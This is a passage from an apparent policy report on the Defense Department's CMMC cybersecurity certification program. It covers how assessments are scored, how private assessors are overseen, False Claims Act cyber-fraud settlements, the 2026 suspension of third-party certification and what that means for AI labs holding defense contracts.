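The C3PAO sends at least two certified assessors. The lead assessor must have at least five years' experience in cybersecurity and three in assessment or audit. According to CSIS, the assessors read the shop's policies and technical records, interview employees and test selected security measures.

NIST's assessment guide breaks the 110 requirements into 320 objectives, and a company meets a requirement only if it satisfies every applicable objective. For example, one requirement is to disable accounts after a defined period of inactivity. A company whose technician always removes old accounts promptly still fails this requirement if it has never defined the period. Assessors also do not accept drafts as evidence.

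A requirement still counts as met if the shop has documented a lasting exception for a machine that cannot comply, or is fixing a temporary problem that arose after it put the measure in place. If the assessors mark a requirement as unmet, the shop can offer more evidence until ten business days after the assessment, provided the assessors have not yet delivered their report.

Checking objectives one by one exposes vague promises, but it also rewards paperwork. The Cyber AB, which heads the assessment system, wrote that while preparing for its own assessment it conducted exercises "solely to satisfy assessment expectations", such as risk assessments worded to contain the terms assessors looked for. It also suggested that DoD add adversarial testing to the program, since Level 2 does not require anyone to try to break in.

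A company that scores 110, the maximum, earns final status. A company that scores at least 88, or 80 percent, can get conditional status if each requirement it has not met is worth only one point. The one exception is a three-point gap for using encryption that has not passed federal testing. The company must also have a security plan and meet five specific requirements on outside connections, public information and physical access.

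The shop that scored itself at 90 in the earlier example would therefore fail. Four of its six gaps, in logging, vulnerability scans, least privilege and multifactor authentication, would each rule out conditional status. If it fixed all four, its score would rise to 106, and it could get conditional status even if its encryption was still untested and it still had no limit on failed logins.

These conditions improve on the open-ended plans of 2017, but a company could still win a contract with a fifth of the requirements unmet, because 22 one-point gaps would give it a score of exactly 88.

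The shop then has 180 days to close its gaps, and a C3PAO must confirm that it has. If the shop misses the deadline, its conditional status expires, it cannot win further contracts that require the status, and DoD can use its ordinary contract remedies. If it succeeds, its final status lasts three years from the date of the conditional status.

The C3PAO issues the certificate and uploads the results to a DoD database. The shop keeps the evidence for six years but gives the C3PAO a hash of each file to upload. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and any change to the file would produce a different one. If DoD later investigates, it can tell whether the shop is showing it the same files it listed for the assessors.

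A company that disagrees with the result appeals first to the C3PAO, and either side can then take the dispute to The Cyber AB for a final decision. Companies that passed too easily have no reason to appeal, so appeals will mostly correct assessments that were too harsh.

The certificate reflects the system as it was when assessed. According to The Cyber AB, a company that makes a significant change to a certified system has to pay for another full assessment, which discourages it from improving its security. This rule could be a serious obstacle for an AI lab, because a lab may rebuild or expand its computing clusters several times in three years.

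### A private system of assessors

DoD expected about 8,350 medium and large companies to need an outside Level 2 assessment, more than DIBCAC could assess alone. DoD therefore turned to private firms to do the assessments and to The Cyber AB to decide which firms could do them.

The Cyber AB signed a memorandum of understanding with DoD in March 2020 and a contract that November. DoD pays the Cyber AB nothing under the contract. C3PAOs pay it one fee to apply and another to activate their authorization, so it depends at least partly on money from the firms it oversees. The regulation requires the Cyber AB to show DoD its plans for raising revenue.

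A subsidiary of The Cyber AB used to train and certify individual assessors. In December 2025, The Cyber AB announced that ISACA, a professional certification association, would take over. GAO reported that the handover was due to finish on April 1, 2026, and by August ISACA was running the program. The Cyber AB still decides which firms may conduct assessments but no longer controls who is qualified to work for them.

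An assessor needs at least three years' experience in cybersecurity, a year in assessment or audit, and a government background investigation. The Cyber AB wants DoD to replace the government investigation with a commercial one. It argues that the government investigation takes months and that contractors' own employees handle CUI without one. But an assessor learns the weaknesses of many defense companies, so a foreign intelligence service could gain more from recruiting an assessor than an employee of any one of those companies.

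The C3PAOs hold records of the same weaknesses. DoD reviews each firm for foreign ownership or influence, and DIBCAC assesses the firm's systems against the 110 requirements before the firm can start work. DIBCAC also assesses The Cyber AB.

### The company chooses and pays its assessor

A company that needs a certificate picks a C3PAO from an online marketplace and pays it a price the two agree on. A C3PAO that fails many clients risks losing business to one that passes them. Standards can slip even if every assessor is honest, because many requirements are worded so loosely that an assessor can pass a borderline case in good faith, and companies will hear from each other which assessors tend to do so.

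DoD wrote several safeguards into the regulation. Nobody may take part in assessing a company they helped prepare for a CMMC assessment within the past three years. C3PAOs and assessors must disclose conflicts of interest, and employees and directors who leave The Cyber AB must stay out of CMMC work for a year. A certified assessor at the C3PAO who is not on the assessment team reviews every assessment. DoD can also investigate a certified company, for example after a tip from someone who knows its security. If DoD sends DIBCAC to reassess the company, DIBCAC's result overrides the certificate.

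The conflict-of-interest rules stop assessors from evaluating their own advice, but they leave the C3PAO dependent on its clients' fees. The internal reviewer works for the same C3PAO and shares its interest in keeping clients. Reassessment by DIBCAC is the best of these safeguards because DIBCAC does not need the company's business. But the regulation sets no minimum number of reassessments, and if they are rare, they will do little to deter a C3PAO from being lenient.

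The Cyber AB defends outside assessment by arguing that government inspection is infeasible on the necessary scale and that self-assessment has a worse conflict of interest, because employees who report security gaps to their bosses may be reporting their own failures. It admits that its own self-assessments were less rigorous than the practice assessment it paid for and DIBCAC's official one. The Cyber AB has a stake in outside assessment, but this admission is credible because it is embarrassing to make.

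This is a good argument for using outside assessors, since even one with some reason to be lenient will usually find more than the company's own staff. But it doesn't justify letting the company choose its assessor. DoD could assign C3PAOs at random and pay them from a common fund that companies contribute to. Companies could not shop for a lower price, but a reputation for leniency would no longer win a C3PAO clients.

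Letting AI labs choose their own assessors would be riskier. There are only a handful of frontier labs, so a C3PAO that lost one as a client could lose much of its business in that field. But with so few labs, a government team could plausibly assess them all, which weakens the case for private assessors.

### How carefully The Cyber AB chose assessors

In January 2025, the Department of Defense Inspector General published an audit of how DoD and The Cyber AB had authorized C3PAOs. The auditors reviewed the application files of 11 of the 48 C3PAOs authorized as of September 2023. They were satisfied with how DoD and The Cyber AB had verified 10 of the 12 requirements for authorization.

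The most widespread problem was how staff were verified. Each C3PAO needed a certified assessor and a certified quality control lead. If a firm said one of these people was an employee, The Cyber AB asked for a business e-mail address and accepted the person if the address matched the firm's usual format. It approved seven firms' assessors and ten firms' quality leads this way. A matching address did not establish that the person still worked there or what their job was.

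At four of the 11 firms, The Cyber AB had not verified that the quality lead was certified. Its chief executive told the auditors that it had not strictly enforced this requirement because it did not think the leads needed technical skills. DoD officials said they had told The Cyber AB about the requirement, but they had never put it in writing. The Cyber AB also had no signed agreement or code of conduct on file for two firms, possibly because it lost the documents when it changed computer systems in 2022.

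The Cyber AB accepted what C3PAOs told it about their staff with hardly any checking, even though DoD had created CMMC because it could not rely on contractors' word. DoD officials told the auditors that they did not review the Cyber AB's authorization records for accuracy.

The auditors also watched DIBCAC assess three candidate C3PAOs. They agreed with 328 of its 330 judgments, which is reassuring about the government's own assessors. Both disagreements concerned the requirement to disable inactive accounts. A candidate C3PAO fails if it misses one requirement, so by the auditors' reading two of the three should have failed. DIBCAC's parent agency conceded the case of a two-employee company that had not defined a period of inactivity. The other company had no procedure for shared group accounts. The agency disputed that finding because the company's cloud system did not allow such accounts.

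The auditors did not choose the 11 firms as a representative sample, and they did not test how well C3PAOs assessed contractors. Their findings are evidence of weak control over who became an assessor, but not evidence that any unqualified assessor certified an insecure company.

DoD partly agreed with all ten recommendations and acted on some. The final program rule requires the person who reviews assessments for quality to be a certified assessor, and DoD told the auditors that every C3PAO would need a new authorization before working under that rule. But DoD did not agree to set up its own quality check on the whole authorization process, preferring to rely on its oversight of The Cyber AB's contract and on an international standard for accreditation bodies. The auditors could not verify that the oversight was taking place, and The Cyber AB did not have to meet the standard until December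 2026 at the earliest. Five recommendations remained unresolved when the audit came out, including one to confirm from employment records that C3PAOs' assessors worked for them.

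## The Justice Department sues over false security claims, 2021 to 2026

The Justice Department launched the Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative in October 2021 to pursue contractors that had made false claims about their security. A month later, DoD announced CMMC 2.0, its redesign of the program. When the Justice Department later joined a suit against Georgia Tech, it said the initiative aimed to find and hold accountable contractors that "fail to fully implement required cybersecurity controls."

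The initiative relied on an existing law, the False Claims Act, which Congress passed during the Civil War to deal with dishonest suppliers.

### What the government has to prove

The False Claims Act covers anyone who knowingly presents a false claim for payment to the government, or who uses a false statement that is material to such a claim. This summary comes from a 2026 opinion by the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, reproduced in Law.co's *Clarissa Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC* (2026). A case therefore requires a claim for federal money, falsity, knowledge and materiality.

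An invoice is a claim under the Act. The shop bills the manufacturer, not DoD, but the manufacturer passes the shop's costs on to DoD, and the Act also covers people who cause someone else to present a false claim.

The claim can be false even if every bracket is perfect. If the shop reports a score of 110 when its true score is 20, it has made a false statement. Its invoices may also be false, because it is asking for payment under a contract that required security it did not provide. If it used the score to win the contract, the government can argue that the lie made every later invoice false.

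Knowledge includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, so the government need not prove that the owner intended to cheat. An owner who decides in good faith that a written policy on memory sticks satisfies requirement 3.8.7 has made a mistake rather than a false claim. An owner who enters a score of 110 without checking the computers has probably been reckless.

A false statement is material if it could naturally influence the decision to pay. A wrong telephone number in the shop's filing would not be material, but a false score is much more likely to be, since DoD told contracting officers to check for scores before awarding contracts.

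Liability in these cases does not require a theft. Shumaker's *DOJ's $2 Million Honeywell Settlement Reinforces Cybersecurity as a False Claims Act*, a law firm's analysis, reports that Brenna Jenny, a Justice Department official, sees the cases as being about misrepresentation and not as a way to punish the victims of hackers. Requiring proof of loss would also favor the companies with the worst monitoring, because a company that keeps no logs may never find out that it has lost anything.

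A company found liable pays three times the government's damages, plus a penalty for each violation.

The Act also lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf. The whistleblower files the suit in secret, and the government has at least 60 days to investigate and decide whether to take over. Courts can extend that period, often to years. If the government declines, the whistleblower can continue alone. A successful whistleblower gets 15 to 30 percent of the money, according to the Whistleblower Law Collaborative, a law firm that represents whistleblowers.

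### MORSECORP's 246-point error

MORSECORP, a software company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, worked for the Army and the Air Force. In January 2021, it reported a score of 104 to DoD, on a scale that runs from −203 to 110 for full compliance. In July 2022, a consultant told the company that its real score was −142.

MORSECORP left its score of 104 in DoD's database. Its head of security, Kevin Berich, sued the company and its chief executive in January 2023, according to the law firm Foley (2025). The government served a subpoena in March, and the company corrected its score in June, eleven months after the consultant's warning.

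The Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million to Settle Cybersecurity* announced the settlement in March 2025 and gives the dates used here. Companies usually settle without admitting anything, but MORSECORP accepted responsibility for a list of facts. It had not fully implemented NIST SP 800-171 between January 2018 and February 2023, and for the first three of those years it had no consolidated security plan for each of its systems. Until September 2022, an outside company hosted its e-mail, and MORSECORP had not ensured that this company met the FedRAMP Moderate baseline or DoD's terms on reporting incidents and preserving evidence.

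We cannot tell from the admissions what the company knew in January 2021, and someone there may have believed the score of 104. From July 2022, anyone who had read the consultant's report could no longer claim to believe it, and the months of silence that followed are the most damaging part of the case. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the settlement covered claims for payment going back to January 2018, so the government did not limit its case to the period after the consultant's report.

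MORSECORP did not correct its score in response to the consultant's assessment. It did so only after an employee, Berich, sued and the government demanded documents. Berich received $851,000.

### Cases from Aerojet Rocketdyne to ILC Dover

The best-known early case began before the initiative. Brian Markus, a former head of cybersecurity at the rocket engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne, sued the company in 2015, alleging that it had misled the government about its security when it won contracts. The government declined to take over the case, so Markus pursued it himself. Aerojet settled for $9 million in 2022, on the second day of the trial. Markus received $2.61 million, or 29 percent of the settlement, close to the legal maximum.

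The next cases involved universities. Pennsylvania State University paid $1.25 million in 2024 over contracts with DoD and NASA. Georgia Tech's research arm paid $875,000 in September 2025 over work for the Air Force and DARPA, DoD's advanced research agency, according to the Department of Justice's *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000 to Resolve Civil Cyber-Fraud*. The government alleged that the lab had no antivirus tools on systems used for sensitive research and lacked a required security plan. It also alleged that Georgia Tech had reported a score of 98 for a "fictitious" computing environment that matched no system used for a contract.

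Georgia Tech denied the allegations and admitted no liability, according to CyberScoop. Report on Research Compliance noted that the sum was smaller than observers had expected (*GA Tech 'Worked Hard to Educate' DOJ; At $875K, FCA Amount Is*, 2025). The government may have doubted parts of its case, or it may only have put a low value on the security it did not receive.

According to the Department of Justice's *Raytheon Companies and Nightwing Group to Pay $8.4M to Resolve False Claims*, Raytheon used a single internal development system on 29 DoD contracts and subcontracts without a security plan for it. Nightwing, which acquired the business after the alleged failures, joined the settlement.

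The case closest to the hypothetical machine shop involves Swiss Automation, a precision machining company. Tirzah Lollar, a lawyer at Arnold & Porter, reports that the company settled for about $420,000 in December 2025 after the government alleged that it had protected technical drawings poorly. Small suppliers can therefore face claims under the Act even if no assessor visits them.

In 2026, LOGZONE, an Alabama company that provides logistics services to the Navy, agreed to pay $507,144 to settle a case that began with the government's own inspection, according to the Department of Justice's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144 to Resolve False Claims Act*. LOGZONE had given itself a perfect score of 110 in October 2021. DIBCAC assessed the company in February 2024 and scored it at −170. The alleged failures continued until March 2025, more than a year after DIBCAC had found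 them.

Honeywell Aerospace paid $2,042,518 in September over one network that allegedly did not meet NIST SP 800-171, according to the Department of Justice's *Honeywell Aerospace Inc. Agrees to Pay Over $2M to Settle False Claims* (2026). On November 3, the defense and aerospace companies ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace agreed to pay $13 million over contracts with the Army, the Missile Defense Agency and NASA. Smoak (2026), in *ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace to Pay Record $13M to Settle Whistleblower-Originated*, called it the largest reported settlement in the series of cybersecurity cases from the past two years.

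The government alleged that ILC Dover had stored sensitive data with an outside cloud company without proper safeguards and had not kept security plans for all its systems. Its parent, Ingersoll Rand, said it learned of the problem after buying the company in June 2024 and had fixed it by October (Starks, 2026, *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government over allegedly failing to meet*). It admitted no liability.

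| Company | Alleged failures | Settled | Amount | What started the case |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| Raytheon and Nightwing | 2015 to 2021 | May 2025 | $8.4 million | Suit by a former engineering director |
| MORSECORP | 2018 to 2023 | March 2025 | $4.6 million | Suit by the head of security |
| ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace | 2018 to 2024 | November 2026 | $13 million | Suit by a former cybersecurity director |
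| Honeywell Aerospace | 2020 to 2023 | September 2026 | $2.0 million | Suit by a former employee |
| LOGZONE | 2021 to 2025 | June 2026 | $507,144 | DIBCAC assessment |

### Contractors' defenses

Because nearly all of these companies settled, courts have said little about how the Act applies to cybersecurity. Contractors have three main defenses, and the best guidance on two of them comes from Supreme Court cases about health care and pharmacies.

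One defense is that the government kept paying. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that if the government pays a claim in full while actually knowing that the company has broken a requirement, that is very strong evidence that the requirement was not material. Contractors can cite several facts to support this defense. DoD's auditors reported in 2019 that security weaknesses were common. DoD also accepted plans in place of finished work and set no minimum passing score. If a contracting officer would have accepted a score of 20, a contractor can fairly question whether a false score of 104 made any difference.

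The trial judge in the Aerojet case gave a partial answer in 2019, when he refused to dismiss the case. He reasoned that even if the government never expected full compliance, the degree of compliance could still have mattered to its decision to award the contract. Knowing that contractors generally fall short is also different from knowing that this contractor does. The defense should be weaker for contracts that require a CMMC status, since a contracting officer may not award them to a company without that status.

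Other contractors argue that the requirement was ambiguous. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), the Supreme Court held that the test is what the company actually believed when it made the claim. A reasonable reading that its lawyers come up with later is no defense if its managers thought at the time that they were breaking the rule. A company that honestly believed its reading is still protected. NIST SP 800-171 is vague enough that this protection should resolve many disputes over a few points, but ambiguity in words like "timely" or "periodically" cannot explain reporting a score of 104 when the actual score was −142.

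The third defense is that the government lost nothing, because it got working engines and nobody stole the data. The Aerojet judge declined to end the case before trial on this ground, because the government had contracted for secure storage of its technical data as well as for engines. Penalties also apply to false claims that caused no loss. But the judge did not decide how much the missing security was worth, and the case settled before a jury could. Damages are tripled, but the total would still be small if a jury valued the missing security near zero.

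### The challenge to whistleblower suits

Some defendants argue that the Constitution bars Congress from letting private citizens sue on the government's behalf. In 2024, a federal judge in Florida accepted one version of this argument and dismissed a Medicare fraud suit by a doctor, Clarissa Zafirov. The judge held that a whistleblower in such a suit exercises the powers of a federal officer, whom the President would have to appoint.

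The Eleventh Circuit reversed that decision on September 1, 2026. It held that a whistleblower is not an officer because the role lasts for one case, brings at most one payment, and cannot pass to a successor. Every other appeals court that has considered the whistleblower provisions has upheld them, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA's Qui Tam Provisions, But Their Future* (2026).

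The Eleventh Circuit sent two other arguments back to the trial judge, who must consider whether the President loses executive power through such suits and whether the President has enough control over them. Three Supreme Court justices suggested in 2023 that the Court should consider the constitutional question in a suitable case, and at least two Fifth Circuit judges have since voiced similar doubts. A challenge to a $1.64 billion jury award had reached the Third Circuit, but the parties have gone to mediation.

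If the challengers won, the Justice Department could still bring its own cases, as it did against LOGZONE, but it would lose its main source of cases. Employees could still report what they knew, but fewer would risk their careers without a share of the money. DIBCAC could not make up for the lost reports, since it had assessed only 357 companies by October 2024.

The government's control over whistleblower suits is one of the better arguments that they are constitutional, but it also limits what whistleblowers can do. On November 13, 2026, the Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a suit about Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trials, *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group*. Willett (2026) wrote for the court that the claims "remain the Government's to control". The government had first declined to join the suit but later moved to end it, arguing, among other things, that the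 suit conflicted with its public-health policy.

### How much the cases deter

In fiscal year 2025, the Justice Department collected more than $52 million in nine cybersecurity settlements, according to Shumaker. That was less than 1 percent of the $6.8 billion the department reported for all False Claims Act cases in *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. Some of the nine settlements were with companies outside defense. Even if all nine had been with the roughly 8,350 companies that DoD expected to need an outside CMMC assessment, only about one in 930 would have settled that year.

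Defendants who settle commonly pay less than triple damages, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2025). It reports that Georgia Tech paid twice the restitution figure of $437,500 and no penalties. Aero Turbine, an aircraft maintenance company, and its private equity owner paid $1.75 million in 2025. The Department of Justice gave them credit for cooperating, and Shumaker puts their damages multiplier at about 1.5.

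Suppose a company saves $100,000 by skipping security measures, and the government values the missing security at the same amount. If the company would pay double that amount when caught, cheating loses money on average only if the chance of being caught is above one half. With triple damages, the threshold is one third. The real chance appears to be far lower. This calculation is crude because the government's figure could be much larger than the company's saving, and a defendant also pays lawyers and may lose future contracts. Those costs would have to be very large to make cheating unprofitable on average.

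Comparing settlements with contract values would be a better test, but the government's announcements of the Raytheon, MORSECORP, LOGZONE and Honeywell settlements do not give them. For the largest companies, the sums are trivial. RTX, Raytheon's parent, had sales of about $81 billion in 2024, so the $8.4 million settlement equals less than an hour of sales. For a machine shop with twenty employees, a settlement the size of Swiss Automation's could wipe out a year's profit. Small suppliers therefore probably fear the Act more than large ones do, although the large ones hold more of what foreign states want.

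Settlements also come late, between five and about ten years after the first alleged failure for the five companies in the table. By then the managers responsible may have left, and a new owner may be paying. This gives buyers a useful reason to examine a company's security before acquiring it, but a thief will have had years to take the drawings before any settlement.

The cases depend heavily on insiders. Employees or former employees began four of the five in the table, as well as the Aerojet, Penn State and Georgia Tech cases. Across all kinds of fraud, whistleblower suits produced $5.34 billion of the 2025 total, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild (2026). Insiders are well placed to catch a false score because they know which computers the company left out. But they come forward only if they understand the rules, notice the gap and are willing to sue an employer. A company whose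 only technician works part-time and also wrote the score is unlikely to have such an insider.

The Act works better for punishing gross dishonesty than for keeping contractors' security up to standard. It may still change behavior more than the odds of a lawsuit justify, because executives want to avoid subpoenas and tend to notice a $13 million settlement in their own industry.

### Self-certification after the suspension

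In July 2026, DoD decided to suspend the next phase of CMMC, so most contractors again vouch for their own compliance. Ramish and Prince (2026) argue in *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks* that this may increase contractors' exposure under the False Claims Act. A company must still affirm that it has Level 2 status, but no outside assessor will have corrected its mistakes first. The affirmation is also a stronger claim than the old scores were, because a company could once report a low score and list its unfinished work, while Level 2 status leaves much less room for gaps.

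Both writers are partners in a law firm that advises contractors, but their argument is sound within its limits. Companies that would have failed an outside assessment can now give themselves a passing one, and each company that does so makes a statement that could be false.

The suspension has probably increased the number of false statements while making each one less likely to come to light and lead to a payment. When a company's score is false, an outside assessment produces a document that contradicts it, and the MORSECORP case shows how damaging such a document can be. Without an assessment, a false score may stay in the database until an employee sues or DIBCAC happens to visit. The suspension also hurts honest companies, because a certificate from an outside assessor would have helped them show that they believed their own scores.

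### When an AI lab would be exposed

A lab is exposed under the False Claims Act only if it seeks federal money and has made a security promise tied to that money. A lab that wrongly tells its customers or the public that its model weights are safe may have broken other laws, but it has not made a false claim on the government. The same is true of a lab that makes an inaccurate security disclosure under California's law on frontier models.

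A lab that signs a defense agreement containing the DFARS clause faces the same risk as MORSECORP if it reports a false score for the system that holds DoD's information. A lab that supplies DoD through another company faces it too, since it can cause that company to present a false claim. The lab's security promise would cover its model weights only if the contract did. Otherwise, a lab could truthfully report a score of 110 while keeping DoD's documents in a well-protected enclave and its weights on badly protected servers elsewhere.

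Even if a contract covered the weights, damages would be based on what the government paid, not on what a thief could gain. Suppose DoD paid a lab $10 million for access to a model, and a court found that the missing security had cost DoD half the value of the deal. The lab would owe $15 million in triple damages, plus penalties, a small fraction of the training cost RAND reported for Gemini Ultra.

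The continued-payment defense would also be unusually strong for a leading lab. DoD can replace a careless machine shop, but if it learned that one of the few frontier labs had fallen short, it might well keep paying because it needed the model. The lab could then cite those payments as evidence that the security promise was not material. The government could also ask a court to dismiss a whistleblower's suit against a lab it depended on, as it did in the vaccine case.

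Labs employ many people who would recognize a false security claim, so insiders should be more useful as whistleblowers there than in a small machine shop. But a whistleblower who got 20 percent of that $15 million would receive $3 million. Some senior employees at leading labs probably hold stock worth more than that, and a successful suit could put it at risk.

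## Third-party certification begins and is suspended, November 2025 to December 2026

On November 10, 2025, DoD began writing CMMC requirements into new contracts. It planned to phase them in over three years so that contractors could prepare and assessment firms could train more staff. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026) sets out the schedule.

| Phase | Planned start | What DoD would add |
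|---|---|---|
| 1 | November 10, 2025 | Self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2 |
| 2 | November 10, 2026 | Level 2 assessments by C3PAOs, the private assessment firms |
| 3 | November 10, 2027 | Level 3 assessments by DIBCAC, DoD's own assessors |
| 4 | November 10, 2028 | A CMMC status for every covered contract |

Some buyers moved faster than the schedule. According to CSIS, several DoD program offices began asking for Level 2 assessments in 2026. Prime contractors also demanded Level 2 from small suppliers that had no CUI, in case the primes needed to share some with them later. A supplier that had to meet only the 15 basic requirements for its current work could therefore be held to all 110.

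### Preparations up to March 2026

DoD estimated in its program rule that about 76,000 businesses would need an assessment by a C3PAO, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Most were small, since DoD expected only about 8,350 medium and large companies to need one.

In December 2025, there were 92 authorized C3PAOs and 633 certified assessors, of whom 290 could lead an assessment, according to GAO. Another 14 firms had passed DIBCAC's inspection and were waiting for authorization, and 14 more were waiting for the inspection.

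DoD's own purchasing staff also needed training. The CMMC office hoped that about 113,000 people, or 70 percent of the relevant staff, would take an introductory online course within a year of the program's start. By September 2025, seven months after the course opened, 267 had completed it.

In March 2026, GAO reported that DoD had not assessed the risk of having too few private assessors or documented how it would respond. DoD officials said this was outside the department's control, and that senior officials could waive the assessment requirement if serious problems arose. GAO replied that waivers would not fix the underlying problem, and that frequent waivers could defeat the program's purpose. DoD's policy also ruled out waivers for work that only cleared defense contractors could do, so those companies' subcontractors would still need certificates.

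GAO criticized DoD for not trying to find out whether assessors were in short supply. GAO itself did not find a shortage. DoD accepted GAO's recommendation to document such risks and plan for them, but stopped the rollout four months later.

### What DoD suspended

On July 13, 2026, DoD's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, and its under secretary for acquisition, Michael Duffey, suspended the move to Phase 2 and put the later deadlines on hold. An attachment, DoD's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Procedures*, gives DoD staff detailed instructions.

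Program managers may now require only a Level 1 or Level 2 self-assessment. If an open solicitation already called for a C3PAO or DIBCAC assessment, they must delete that requirement, and the contracting officer must amend the solicitation as soon as practicable. For contracts already signed, the officer must remove the requirement before exercising the next option or during the next scheduled administrative change. The instructions also forbid waivers during the review, apparently because program managers can no longer require the outside assessments that a waiver would lift.

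The 110 requirements, incident reporting and self-assessment stayed in force, and DoD did not say how many government-led assessments it would carry out. The machine shop still has to do all the security work to protect its bracket drawing, but it no longer has to expect an outside assessor.

These instructions are for DoD staff, so the manufacturer could apparently still insist that the shop get a certificate.

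In the memorandum, quoted in Latham & Watkins' *What Defense Contractors Should Know About DoD Suspension of CMMC Phase 2*, Davies argued that "prohibitive compliance costs, severe shortages in third-party assessment capacity, and complex regulatory timelines" were driving small businesses and new entrants away from defense work. Duffey said that DoD could not expect companies to build quickly if they were "drowning in peacetime paperwork", according to the Department of War's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (2026). The federal Small Business Administration (SBA), which had lobbied for relief, endorsed the decision.

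On the day of the announcement, Davies said her office had not yet told The Cyber AB, the body that authorizes C3PAOs, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD halts cybersecurity requirements for CMMC Phase 2*. Neither she nor Duffey ruled out canceling the program.

### Were there too few assessors?

Davies told reporters that more than 100,000 companies needed outside assessments and that the about 100 assessors who could provide them were too few.

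Her comparison exaggerates the problem. The 100 assessors must be firms, because there were already 633 certified individuals in December. Her count of companies is also well above the 76,000 in DoD's rule. SBA (2026) gave a still higher figure of more than 120,000 small businesses. But it described Phase 2 as requiring either a self-assessment or an outside one, so its figure probably includes companies that would never have needed a C3PAO. Companies also needed a certificate only when they sought a contract that required one, so not all of them had to be certified by November 10.

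*Rulemaking by Memo* (McLaughlin and Rishikof 2026) argues that assessors had time to spare. Using monthly figures that The Cyber AB announced at its public meetings, the paper reports that C3PAOs issued 1,666 new Level 2 certificates in the eight months from November 2025 to June 2026, with 123 in the first month and 279 in the last. It estimates that assessors working at half their capacity could have issued about 2,939. DoD had expected only about 500 companies to get certified in the first year.

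The number of certificates is recorded, but the spare capacity is an estimate that depends on how many assessments a team can complete in a month. The count also leaves out companies that failed, which also took assessors' time. Still, C3PAOs more than doubled their monthly output in seven months, which would have been difficult if they had been fully booked at the start.

If assessors had free time, it was probably because many contractors were not ready to be assessed. In the 2026 survey of defense contractors described earlier, the average company gave itself a score of 51, while even a conditional certificate requires 88. MeriTalk reported on a survey of companies that considered themselves "audit-ready", in which 60 percent had a current score on file with DoD, 36 percent used a cloud platform that had passed the government's FedRAMP review, and 29 percent had both. The cloud figure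 may understate readiness, because a company that keeps its CUI on its own servers does not need such a platform. The missing scores are stronger evidence that companies were not ready, since DoD has required them from bidders with CUI since 2020.

Some contractors had delayed because the program took years to start, according to DefenseScoop. Their delay was understandable, since DoD had already announced and withdrawn one version of CMMC, and a company that waited in 2021 had saved money.

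Assessors had idle time in early 2026, but there might still have been too few of them later. Certificates last three years, so keeping 76,000 companies certified would take about 2,100 assessments a month. C3PAOs issued 279 certificates in June. McLaughlin and Rishikof's estimate of C3PAO output at half capacity reached just over 400 a month, which implies roughly 800 at full capacity, still far below 2,100. If output had kept doubling every six months, as it did up to June, C3PAOs would have reached 2,100 a month around the end of 2027, a year before Phase 4. Growth that fast is hard to sustain when each new assessor needs years of experience and a government background investigation.

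In *Reforming CMMC RFI*, its response to DoD's review, the assessment firm Redspin praised the pause and agreed that the certification model "does not scale" to more than 100,000 companies. Redspin may have wanted to please DoD, but it makes money from assessments and had little reason to invent a problem with them.

The evidence suggests that contractors were the bottleneck in mid-2026 and that assessors would probably have become one later. George Mason University's *CMMC Phase 2 Delay* (2026) similarly describes both contractors' readiness and assessors' capacity as uneven. Suspending Phase 2 avoided the later shortage of assessors but removed the deadline that was pushing contractors to prepare. DoD could have kept the deadline for companies with the most sensitive information and given the others more time.

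### What certification costs, and what contractors already owed

Published estimates of the cost range from about $31,000 to nearly $600,000, mainly because they measure different things.

| What the estimate covers | Amount | Source |
|---|---:|---|
| The C3PAO's fee, for a small company | About $31,000 | DoD estimate, reported by CSIS |
| The first outside assessment and affirmation, including the fee and the small company's own preparation | About $102,000 | DoD estimate, reported by CSIS |
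| An outside assessment, across businesses of different sizes | $104,670 to $117,768 | DoD rule, reported by Pillsbury |
| All compliance costs for a small company that assesses itself | Up to $388,600 | SBA |
| All compliance costs for a small company that needs an outside assessment | Up to $593,800 | SBA |

DoD's estimate left out the cost of the security measures themselves, such as new login tools, encryption, a separate network for CUI, and staff to run them. It reasoned that contractors with CUI have had to pay for these since 2017. SBA's estimate included them. Reports often confuse the two kinds of estimate. For example, Washington Technology's *CMMC suspension caught industry off guard, but the reasons did not* (2026) described SBA's figure of almost $600,000 as the cost of an outside assessment.

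McLaughlin and Rishikof argue that a company has to spend roughly $388,600 whether or not an assessor visits, so the suspension saves it only $205,200, the difference between SBA's two totals. This is mostly right. The lower total must include some costs of self-assessment and paperwork as well as security, but DoD still requires those too. The $205,200 may overstate the saving, since it is about twice DoD's estimate for an assessment. Some of it may arise because companies that need an outside assessment have larger or more complicated networks.

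Davies also said that the later phases could cost small and medium-sized businesses more than $7 billion a year. If 76,000 companies each paid DoD's estimated price every three years, the assessments would cost $2.7 billion to $3 billion a year. The $7 billion figure therefore probably includes security work that the suspension did not cancel, or is based on higher prices or more companies.

DoD may have underestimated the cost of certification. The SBA Office of Advocacy, which speaks for small businesses within the government, told DoD so during the rulemaking. One contractor told ExecutiveGov that a practice Level 2 assessment alone had cost $40,000. A company that fails the real assessment has to pay for another.

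The cost can be serious for a small firm even at DoD's figure. For the machine shop with twenty employees, $102,000 every three years comes to $1,700 per employee each year. The shop also has to pay before it knows whether it will win the work. A contractor with a cost-reimbursement contract may be able to charge some of the expense to the government, but one with a fixed-price contract has to include it in its bid. During the rulemaking, companies asked DoD to confirm that it would reimburse reassessments, and DoD declined. According to CSIS, the expense favors established contractors, whose networks may already comply, over companies seeking their first defense contract.

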